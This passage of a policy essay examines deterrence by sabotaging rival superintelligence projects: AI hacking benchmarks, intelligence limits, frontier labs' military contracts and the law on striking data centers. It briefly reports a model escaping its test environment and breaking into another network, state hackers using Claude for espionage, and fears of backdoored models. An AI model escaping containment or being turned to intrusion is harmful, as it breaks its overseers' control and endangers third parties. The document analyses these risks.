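That work is taking less human effort. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models by letting them attack simulated networks it builds, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. They worked without human help and found attack routes that the designers hadn't planted.

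GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that stop the public version from hacking, although this matters less for deterrence, since a government with its own copy of a model could do the same. Zero Energy also simulates a corporate network, so the result is stronger evidence about spying on a lab than about wrecking its cooling system.

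Progress has been fast by other measures too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A few months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says this progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

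States have begun to use such models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work, and attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in another Asian country. Booz Allen is an American defense contractor that urges more spending in this field, so its account needs independent confirmation. Even less is public about American practice. The Pentagon buys frontier models from commercial labs, but whether it uses them to break into foreign networks is secret.

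This secrecy is a problem for MAIM, which requires rivals to know that a state is ready to sabotage them. A state can't demonstrate a particular way into a rival's data center without prompting the rival to close it. Public tests like AISI's partly solve this problem, because they show every government roughly what an AI attacker can do without revealing anyone's plans.

AI may also make sabotage harder to control. Booz Allen describes a July 2026 incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's working network. Stuxnet escaped because of a mistake in its code, but it could only copy itself, whereas an AI saboteur that strayed could choose new targets. In Maschmeyer's terms, frontier models offer great speed but perhaps less control. An attack that spread from a training cluster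 to a hospital would make it harder to keep a dispute limited.

### Whether rivals can see how close a project is

Any attacker must first know which project to hit. The hardware is the easier part to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but its public catalog covers buildings that house only 15% of the world total. An intelligence agency should be able to do better, since Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources.

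A determined government might still hide an AI project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats a secret national project as one of its main threats, and describes a state that is very good at security and may have data centers nobody else knows about. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that outsiders might never find a frontier-scale underwater site once it was running, though they would have a much better chance during construction or maintenance. Large training runs currently need so much hands-on repair that running them underwater would be extremely difficult.

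Jason Ross Arnold's commentary in AI Frontiers is mostly about a different difficulty. Finding a project's chips doesn't reveal how close it is to superintelligence, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an agency understands them. The work is spread over many companies and sites, including at least a dozen American labs. Spying is also provocative, because a state that copies a lab's files to check on its progress can use them to catch up.

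Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI projects more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones. American labs have poor security, whereas Chinese labs work closely with a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which makes some of their progress visible without spying. A state could also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is.

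Hendrycks and Khoja argue that some critics, including Arnold, blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections estimate months to years, which would leave rivals time to act.

If they are right about the timing, Arnold's worry about sudden bursts is much less serious. But progress would still be hard to judge, even for a spy who can read everything, because, as MIRI points out, AI's help to researchers grows smoothly. An agency might learn that AI did 60% of a lab's research in March and 65% in April, and still not know when to call it a recursion. Delaney adds that officials can follow a technology closely and still misjudge what it will do. Many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, so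 they might understand an American project accurately and not be alarmed by it.

Model theft could reduce the danger as well as add to it. Delaney suggests that China may feel no need to attack if it expects to follow closely behind, partly by stealing American models. A government that can copy its rival's best models every few months has less reason to fear a permanent disadvantage. That would keep the peace, but it would also put the most capable models in more hands, which conflicts with the proposal's chapter on nonproliferation.

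### Missing a real bid and attacking a harmless project

An agency that watches for superintelligence projects can miss a real one or raise the alarm over a harmless project. It can reduce either error fairly easily by accepting more of the other, but it needs better information to reduce both at once.

Suppose a country has 40 large AI sites, and a rival knows that exactly one of them hosts a superintelligence project. The rival's analysts flag suspicious sites, with error rates that are again invented for this example.

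| Quality of the intelligence | Chance of flagging the real bid | Chance of flagging a harmless site | Chance that a flagged site hosts the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary, but analysts demand more evidence | 50% | 1% | 56% |
| Better sources | 90% | 1% | 70% |

In the earlier example, a state would attack a commercial site in peacetime only if it put the chance that the site housed a bid for superintelligence above 43%. With ordinary intelligence, its analysts usually flag the right site, but they also flag about two harmless ones, so the state would never attack. If the analysts demand more evidence, their warnings become strong enough to act on, but they miss the real bid half the time. The state could also still start a needless war by acting on a false warning.

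AI could supply the better sources in the last row by breaking into more networks and reading more of the files there. But a state that trusts its intelligence more will attack more readily, and three in ten of the sites it flags would still be harmless. If the state thought there was only an even chance that any of the 40 sites hosted a bid, the share of flagged sites that do host one would fall from 70% to 53%. An opponent who knows that AI reads the stolen files also has a reason to plant misleading documents.

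### The paradox of needing frontier AI

These demands create a problem for any state that wants to enforce MAIM:

1. To deter a superintelligence project, a state needs strong AI for cyber operations and intelligence.
2. The strongest AI for these purposes comes from frontier models.
3. So the state must stay near the frontier that it wants others not to cross.

A state can have a frontier model without using it to automate AI research, just as it can have nuclear power without building a bomb. But the gap between the two is narrowing, and it's hard to improve one of a model's abilities without improving others. MIRI notes that a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research. So each time a state upgrades its AI hackers, it also comes closer to being able to automate the research it wants to forbid.

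The rival's defenses add to the pressure, because a state's AI has to get past the other side's AI, which is also improving. The United States and China could each sincerely intend to stop just short of a recursion and still keep advancing their AI to avoid losing the ability to monitor each other. To Beijing, an American program to build better tools for watching Chinese labs would look a lot like a program to build better AI.

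There are several ways a state might try to escape.

**Specialized models.** A state could train a model to be good at hacking and little else, but the models that beat Zero Energy are general, and breaking into an unfamiliar network draws on broad skills in reading code and planning. Keeping the model fixed and improving what surrounds it is more promising. Booz Allen argues that the danger comes increasingly from the whole system, including the tools a model can use and the software that directs it. Tools for breaking into networks are less useful for designing new AI than a smarter model would be. This approach could give a state some time, but a fixed model will presumably fall behind eventually.

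AISI's results are discouraging for a state that wants to rely on older models. The GPT-6 models beat Zero Energy every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the length of tasks doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is a year behind can handle tasks only about a sixth as long. But an older model can still get into a badly defended network, and leads in this field are often short. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. A state could therefore stay a few months behind the leaders, which is a little safer than leading but still close to the frontier.

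The Chinese group in Anthropic's 2025 report used Anthropic's own model, Claude. A state can apparently attack with a frontier model that it neither built nor bought, at least until the supplier notices. However, this method seems poorly suited to sabotaging Anthropic itself, and a supplier could withdraw the model during a crisis, when the state most needed it.

**Human agents.** Stuxnet got into Natanz on a thumb drive carried by an unwitting Iranian, ProPublica recounts. A well-placed engineer could also reveal whether people are still doing the research, which satellites and stolen files leave unclear. Human agents are probably the best way around the intelligence half of the problem. But recruiting one can take years, and a project that has handed its research to AI needs fewer people who know what is going on.

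A state could also use drones instead of cyber sabotage, since drones need no frontier model to hit a building. It would still have to know which building to hit, and a drone strike would be a more dangerous escalation than a cyberattack. Human agents and drones could therefore, in principle, support a crude form of MAIM without frontier AI. The gentler form that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer, which relies on hidden and limited cyberattacks, does seem to need frontier AI.

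### Whether AI favors the attacker or the defender

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner to repair. The owner has some advantages, such as the source code, network logs and the right to disconnect a machine, but an attacker needs only one way in. Ordinary companies may take weeks to install a repair, so cheap AI hacking will probably leave them worse off for some time.

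Unlike an ordinary company, a frontier lab can use its newest model to defend its own networks before releasing it. If one generation of models makes as much difference in defense as it did on Zero Energy, a lab with a clear lead could become very hard to break into. It would still depend on suppliers, power companies and employees with weaker security, so a rival might be able to disrupt its power supply even if it couldn't reach the model.

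Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should discourage labs from aiming for the highest level of security, so that rivals can monitor them and cyberattacks keep working. Labs could accept this more easily when good security was expensive and slow. Once a lab's own AI can provide it cheaply, the lab would have to leave gaps on purpose, and criminals could find them too.

Timing also makes deterrence harder. A lab's defenses are weakest early in a bid for superintelligence, when there is little evidence that the project is unusual. As the lab uses AI to develop better AI, the evidence improves, but so does the AI that guards its network. A government that waited to be sure might find that its hackers could no longer get in, leaving it with only missiles and drones as threats.

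## Frontier AI companies as defense contractors, 2024 to 2026

The American government doesn't train frontier models. If it wants one to search stolen files, break into a foreign network or help plan an air campaign, it has to get the model from a company that also sells to schools and banks. A rival who watches that company may be looking at part of a weapons program, a bid for superintelligence, or an ordinary business with a large customer. The answer depends partly on what the company does for the armed forces, and public arguments often confuse four different ties:

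- The company sells general access to a model that other customers can also use.
- It adapts a model for military users, for instance by making it less likely to refuse questions about weapons.
- It shares computing facilities, so that military work runs in data centers that also serve civilians.
- It develops weapons, or software for a particular weapon.

### From bans to partnerships

OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when the company deleted those words, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts. OpenAI still told customers not to develop weapons. That June, Anthropic announced exceptions to its policy so that selected government agencies could use its model, Claude, to analyze foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on weapons design and malicious hacking. In February 2025, Google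 dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

The first partnerships came in late 2024. On November 1, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military chatbot on Llama, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Meta said its license forbade this, but it had no practical way to enforce the license. Three days later, Meta allowed American defense agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin to use Llama. The same week, Anthropic joined Amazon and Palantir, a data analysis company, to offer Claude on classified networks. In December, OpenAI and Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, agreed to work on systems that detect and stop drone attacks.

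Meta offered general access for free, and Anthropic's arrangement used Amazon's computing facilities. The Anduril partnership is the clearest early case of a frontier lab helping to develop a weapon, though a defensive one.

### The 2025 contracts and the military's AI platform

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. xAI also made its ordinary products available to every federal agency, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

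The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The contracts cover prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Under the contracts, the Pentagon may brief the labs on its missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where frontier AI is heading, and help it forecast the risks of future models so that it can "avoid strategic surprise".

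This exchange matters to MAIM because the Pentagon would probably learn before any foreign government if one of the four labs came close to an intelligence recursion. A rival who had read the contracts would not believe Washington was unaware, though the Pentagon may learn less than that rival would assume. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts have so far offered little evidence, and that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products.

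The contracts are small by the standards of frontier AI. A lab that spends billions of dollars on hardware would do much the same research without an extra $200 million over two years.

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform for unclassified work, initially with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined it by the end of August 2026. In five months, more than 1.3 million people used the platform and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil at all, and could do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. Most of this is general access for routine work such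 as drafting emails, and a rival has little reason to care which chatbot the military uses for that.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Until early 2026, Claude was the only model that the Pentagon had authorized for classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models dedicated to national security customers.

The terms were looser than Anthropic's public ones. By January 2026, they permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This doesn't prove that such operations took place, but it is unusually direct evidence that the American military could use a frontier model for the kind of attack preferred under MAIM. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans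 throughout.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

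The Pentagon's practical objection was that the boundaries of the two categories are unclear. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed senior official called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the military call the company in real time when it wanted an exception. He took this as a demand for a say in operations. The objection has some force, since commanders would not want to call a vendor during an attack. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

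Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with hostile saboteurs in mind, or perhaps compel it to supply the model. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on March 3, under two separate laws.

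The government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that the judge cites.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

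On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was arguing only that it could not trust Anthropic.

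On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a security risk. The majority thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

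The rulings concern different laws, but the judges also differed in how far they would defer to the Pentagon. Together, the rulings seem to leave other agencies free to use Claude while the Pentagon excludes it from its own systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and they had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

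A supplier's limited view of how the military uses its models bears on deterrence. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts to Claude Gov, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Its usage policy is only a written promise. Anthropic therefore could not assure a foreign government that nobody was using Claude to choose targets, because it would not know.

Distrust of a model can also disrupt its military users. Delaney imagined China disabling an American model just by claiming publicly to have hidden malicious code in it. In 2026, the Pentagon declared that its main classified model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", without evidence that anyone had put them there, and spent at least six months removing the model. Its motives were mixed, so this was not a clean test of Delaney's idea. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a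 mistake and that the department now wanted several, which would also make such sabotage less effective.

### Who took the classified work, and on what terms

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified deployment on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", and they will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The second clause therefore restricts only the use of weapons for which human control is already required, and, as Paul Scharre has pointed out, official policy does not require a person in the loop for every weapon.

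OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company controls, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which this arrangement rules out. That argument is convincing for a small drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for a command system that runs in a data center and assigns targets to a thousand drones at once.

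On March 2, the two sides added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, still told The Intercept (2026), "I'm not confident in the language at all." He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

OpenAI's contract covers adapting its models for the military as well as providing access to them. Its engineers may work inside military commands. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that includes a request for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation.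 The government has redacted the text under the same heading in the version both sides signed on February 27, so the extent of the adaptation is unknown.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, and the startup Reflection. The announcement permits "lawful operational use" and lists no exceptions. Nvidia is best known for chips, and Amazon and Oracle mainly run data centers for others, so grouping all eight as "frontier artificial intelligence companies" makes it easy to confuse supplying a model with supplying a data center. In a July letter to the Pentagon, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that Congress and the public did not know how the military used the tools.

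Michael said that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work away from Claude and expected to finish that month. He said that users of one targeting system preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The war with Iran had begun by March 1, two days after Trump's order, and Claude was still on the military's networks.

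Officials have confirmed part of the story on the record. Claude had been running inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and rank targets. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* quotes Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps as saying on March 20 that his service would not use Claude within Maven. The appeals court wrote in an April order that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. None of these statements describes what Claude did in Iran.

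Reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war depend on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command used Claude in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". According to McNamee's account of the Washington Post's reporting, sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven while the system supplied targets and priorities in real time. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that CBS News had sources for similar claims. Three news organizations reported much the same thing, and the phase-out period allowed it, so the military very likely used Claude in the war. It's much less clear whether Claude proposed targets or only summarized reports for the people who chose them. Scientific American describes its work for the Pentagon as summarizing information.

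Bloomberg asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he didn't know, which is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models.

An Iranian planner in March would have had no better source than the newspaper reports. If a government at war believes that an AI model is finding targets for its enemy, it will treat the computers behind that model as part of the enemy's forces, whether or not a court later establishes the details.

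### Chinese companies and the People's Liberation Army

Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in the mid-2010s. The strategy is meant to let China's military draw on civilian companies and universities, and to let civilian industry benefit from military research. A 2017 law also obliges Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work. American officials sometimes conclude from these policies that every Chinese AI lab is in effect a military one.

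In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but many of the organizations that won more than one contract were companies with no declared state ownership. One was iFlytek Digital, which specializes in speech and language software.

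Those records end just before DeepSeek released its R1 model. In October 2025, Reuters reported on a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. The state arms maker Norinco had already shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself on support missions. A PLA hospital had begun to use DeepSeek to suggest treatments.

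These documents are limited evidence. A tender shows what a unit wants, which it may never get. More importantly, DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military engineer can install the model without telling the company. Norinco developed the vehicle, and DeepSeek's known contribution was publishing a model that anyone with a good enough computer can run. In June 2025, an American official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. That would go beyond publishing models, but the tenders don't show such help. In January 2025, the American government had publicly accused Zhipu, another Chinese lab, of aiding military modernization and restricted exports to it. Zhipu denied the accusation.

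Open weights help rivals understand each other, because American analysts can download a DeepSeek model that the PLA has installed and test what it can do. Chinese analysts can't do that with Claude Gov, but they can read American contracts. For example, Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) examined the May agreements within six weeks and noted the Pentagon's wish to avoid depending on any one supplier.

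### What a military tie says about a lab's research

If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign lab works for its country's armed forces, how much more should the agency suspect an attempt to build superintelligence?

Selling the military general access to a lab's models reveals hardly anything about the lab's own research, because the military is buying an existing product that the lab would have built for its other customers anyway. Nearly every American frontier lab has also had a Pentagon contract of some kind since 2025, so having one doesn't help identify which lab is dangerous. The same reasoning applies to parts. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that software running on Nvidia chips had guided fully autonomous drones. Selling a chip that someone else puts into a drone reveals nothing about Nvidia's own research, however lethal the drone is.

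Military use of an AI lab's computing facility should change how a rival sees the building, because it changes what the rival could gain or risk by attacking it and perhaps the building's status under the law of war. But the military's work and the lab's research can be unrelated, even if they run in neighboring halls.

Adapting a model is more ambiguous. Making a finished model refuse fewer requests takes little computing compared with training it, and does not improve the model's ability to do AI research. If the work stays in a separate military version, a rival learns almost nothing about the lab's main research. The July 2025 contracts make that separation harder to assume, because they allow the military's briefings to influence what the labs develop next. They also list cybersecurity and autonomous systems among the areas in which the Pentagon hoped to refine frontier models. A lab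 that improved its general model's hacking ability to satisfy the Pentagon would probably also bring the model closer to automating research.

Of a lab's military ties, weapons development is the one that should change how a rival interprets its research, because the lab then has teams whose results are meant for combat and a quick route from a discovery to the armed forces. Even so, weapons work is weak evidence that a lab is pursuing superintelligence. Software that helps shoot down drones needs only a small fraction of a frontier lab's computing power, and a lab intent on recursive self-improvement would have good reason to keep its best engineers on other work.

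A lab's weapons work mostly increases how much a rival stands to lose if the lab makes a breakthrough. In the earlier inequality, it raises L, the loss an attacker averts by stopping a real bid, and barely changes q, the suspicion that a bid exists. If L rises from 100 to 150 for a commercial data center in peacetime, the threshold for sabotage falls from 43% to about 32%. A rival who puts the chance of a secret bid at 40% would then attack a lab that builds weapons but not an ordinary lab, given the same evidence about superintelligence.

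This is why confusing the four ties is harmful. If Chinese planners treat all eight companies in the May announcement as weapons developers, or if American planners treat every lab whose model appears in a PLA tender as one, they will lower the threshold for a whole industry, including companies that have only sold a subscription or published a file. The labs could correct some of this confusion themselves. OpenAI published more of its terms than its competitors did, and a foreign reader can learn from those terms that the company doesn't put its models on drones. But the contract's "System Oversight" section, which might show who checks that this stays true, is fully redacted.

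## When an AI company's data center is a lawful target

Two bodies of international law bear on whether a state may attack the computers behind a rival's AI model. The law on resorting to force governs when a state may use force against another at all. The law of armed conflict governs what each side may attack once they are fighting, and it binds aggressor and victim equally. MAIM is mostly a plan for peacetime, so its biggest legal problem is the law on resorting to force. The data center strikes of 2026 took place in wars, and lawyers have judged them mainly by the law of armed conflict.

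### Sabotage in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, though the United States, China and Russia could each veto a resolution against their own AI projects. A state may also defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

Much of MAIM's escalation ladder falls short of a use of force. International law has no general ban on espionage. Corrupting a training run so that the model performs poorly breaks nothing physical, so it is probably not a use of force, although it may violate the other state's sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it broke centrifuges. A cyberattack that shut off a data center's cooling and ruined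 the chips would presumably count too. A missile strike is clearly a use of force, and one that burned down a frontier campus would very likely be an armed attack, which gives the victim a right to respond with force. This is one reason to expect C, the cost of retaliation in the earlier inequality, to be higher for missiles than for software.

Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defense, but a state that sabotages a training run has not suffered an attack. Many governments accept that a state may act just before an attack arrives. In the classic formula, set out in 1841, the American secretary of state Daniel Webster required a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run does not fit this standard well, because it may fail, and if it succeeds, the government that controls the result still has to decide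 to attack someone. The United States reads the requirement more loosely and considers whether waiting would waste the last good chance to prevent an attack. That reading suits an intelligence recursion better, since rivals might have only months to act. Even so, it applies only if somebody is planning an attack, and developing a capability does not amount to planning one.

States have responded inconsistently to attacks on nuclear reactors. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but few governments objected when Israel bombed a Syrian one in 2007. In both cases, Israel could argue that the site had one dangerous purpose. That is much harder to argue about the data center of a company that also runs a public chatbot.

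Self-defense is an even weaker justification when the fear is that a rival will lose control of its superintelligence, because no state intends any harm. A plea of necessity fits better, since it can excuse a wrongful act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. But the 2001 articles on state responsibility from the UN's International Law Commission do not let this plea excuse aggression. At most, it might cover covert interference with a training run.

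Building a superintelligence also breaks no existing rule. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state may arm itself as it likes, apart from limits it has accepted. A superintelligence project alone therefore doesn't justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts short of force that a state may take only against a state that has broken the law. If the United States and China agreed to ban superintelligence projects, a breach by one would give the other a legal basis for some kinds of covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM can start without a treaty. They may be right, but a treaty would make its less escalatory steps much easier to defend.

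The threat itself is also a legal problem. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be unlawful. A nuclear power can at least say that it threatens only to answer an attack. A state following MAIM would threaten to act before one, and the proposal calls for states to announce their escalation ladders in advance, including missile strikes. Governments have made many unlawful threats without much consequence, so the rule is unlikely to restrain a frightened government, but it would make it harder to win allies for the policy.

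The law of targeting applies even when a state strikes before a war has begun. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, points out that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain itself started an armed conflict with both countries. Likewise, a missile fired at a foreign data center in peacetime would have to satisfy both the law on when states may use force and the law of targeting.

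### The two-part test

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives and treats every other object as civilian. The definition is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the definition binds them too, as customary law. An object must meet both parts of the test at the time of the attack:

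1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes "an effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it "offers a definite military advantage".

Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer by the law professor Michael Schmitt, explains the terms. A warplane qualifies by its nature, even in a hangar, and a bridge may qualify by its location. "Use" means what the enemy is doing with the object now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it later. An ordinary commercial data center can realistically qualify only by use or purpose. It becomes civilian again if the armed forces leave and nobody has good reason to expect them back.

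According to the March analysis, a data center itself has to serve the military to meet the test, so a contract between Amazon and a military does not decide the building's status. A data center serves the military if it stores intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI, but not if it only holds personnel files on government park rangers. This requirement is fairly easy to meet. However, the advantage from attacking the building must be concrete and military, so bankrupting a company or frightening voters into demanding peace doesn't count.

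The prevailing view is that an attacker must presume an object is civilian when the facts are in doubt. How sure a commander must be depends partly on what the attack would achieve and how many civilians would suffer if the information were wrong.

MAIM depends on q, the chance in the earlier inequality that a site hosts a bid for superintelligence. The targeting test depends on how likely it is that the site helps the enemy's armed forces, so a government could be certain that a building houses a superintelligence project and still have no right to bomb it.

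### Shared buildings

The law has no separate category for dual-use objects, which serve civilians and a military at the same time. A dual-use object that meets both parts of the test is a military objective, and the share of civilian use makes no difference at that stage. Schmitt's example is a power plant that feeds one military command post and sends nearly all its electricity to civilians.

What an attacker may target then depends on where the object's boundaries lie. If an army keeps fuel in two of a depot's ten tanks, only those two are military objectives. But if it keeps equipment in one corner of a warehouse, most lawyers treat the whole warehouse as a military objective. Schmitt holds the minority view that the rest of a building stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit it alone.

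*Dual-Purpose Objects*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, divides a data center into its building and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications, and says attackers should assess each one. In practice the parts are hard to separate. Lawfare notes that a cloud provider may store military and civilian data on the same machines and separate them with access controls. In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?* ("Which server may I attack?"), Sävland (2026), a Swedish army captain, imagines a brigade staff that has found the digital service feeding the enemy's targeting. The service runs in a commercial cloud that can move the work from one server to another, so the staff can't say whether its target is one server, several or the entire center.

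The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers disagree about what to count inside a shared building. The United States and Israel consider a building that can't be attacked in part to be military throughout, so they don't weigh ruined civilian servers against the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes these rules, holds that those losses count. Under both views, the attacker must count people inside and damage to other buildings.

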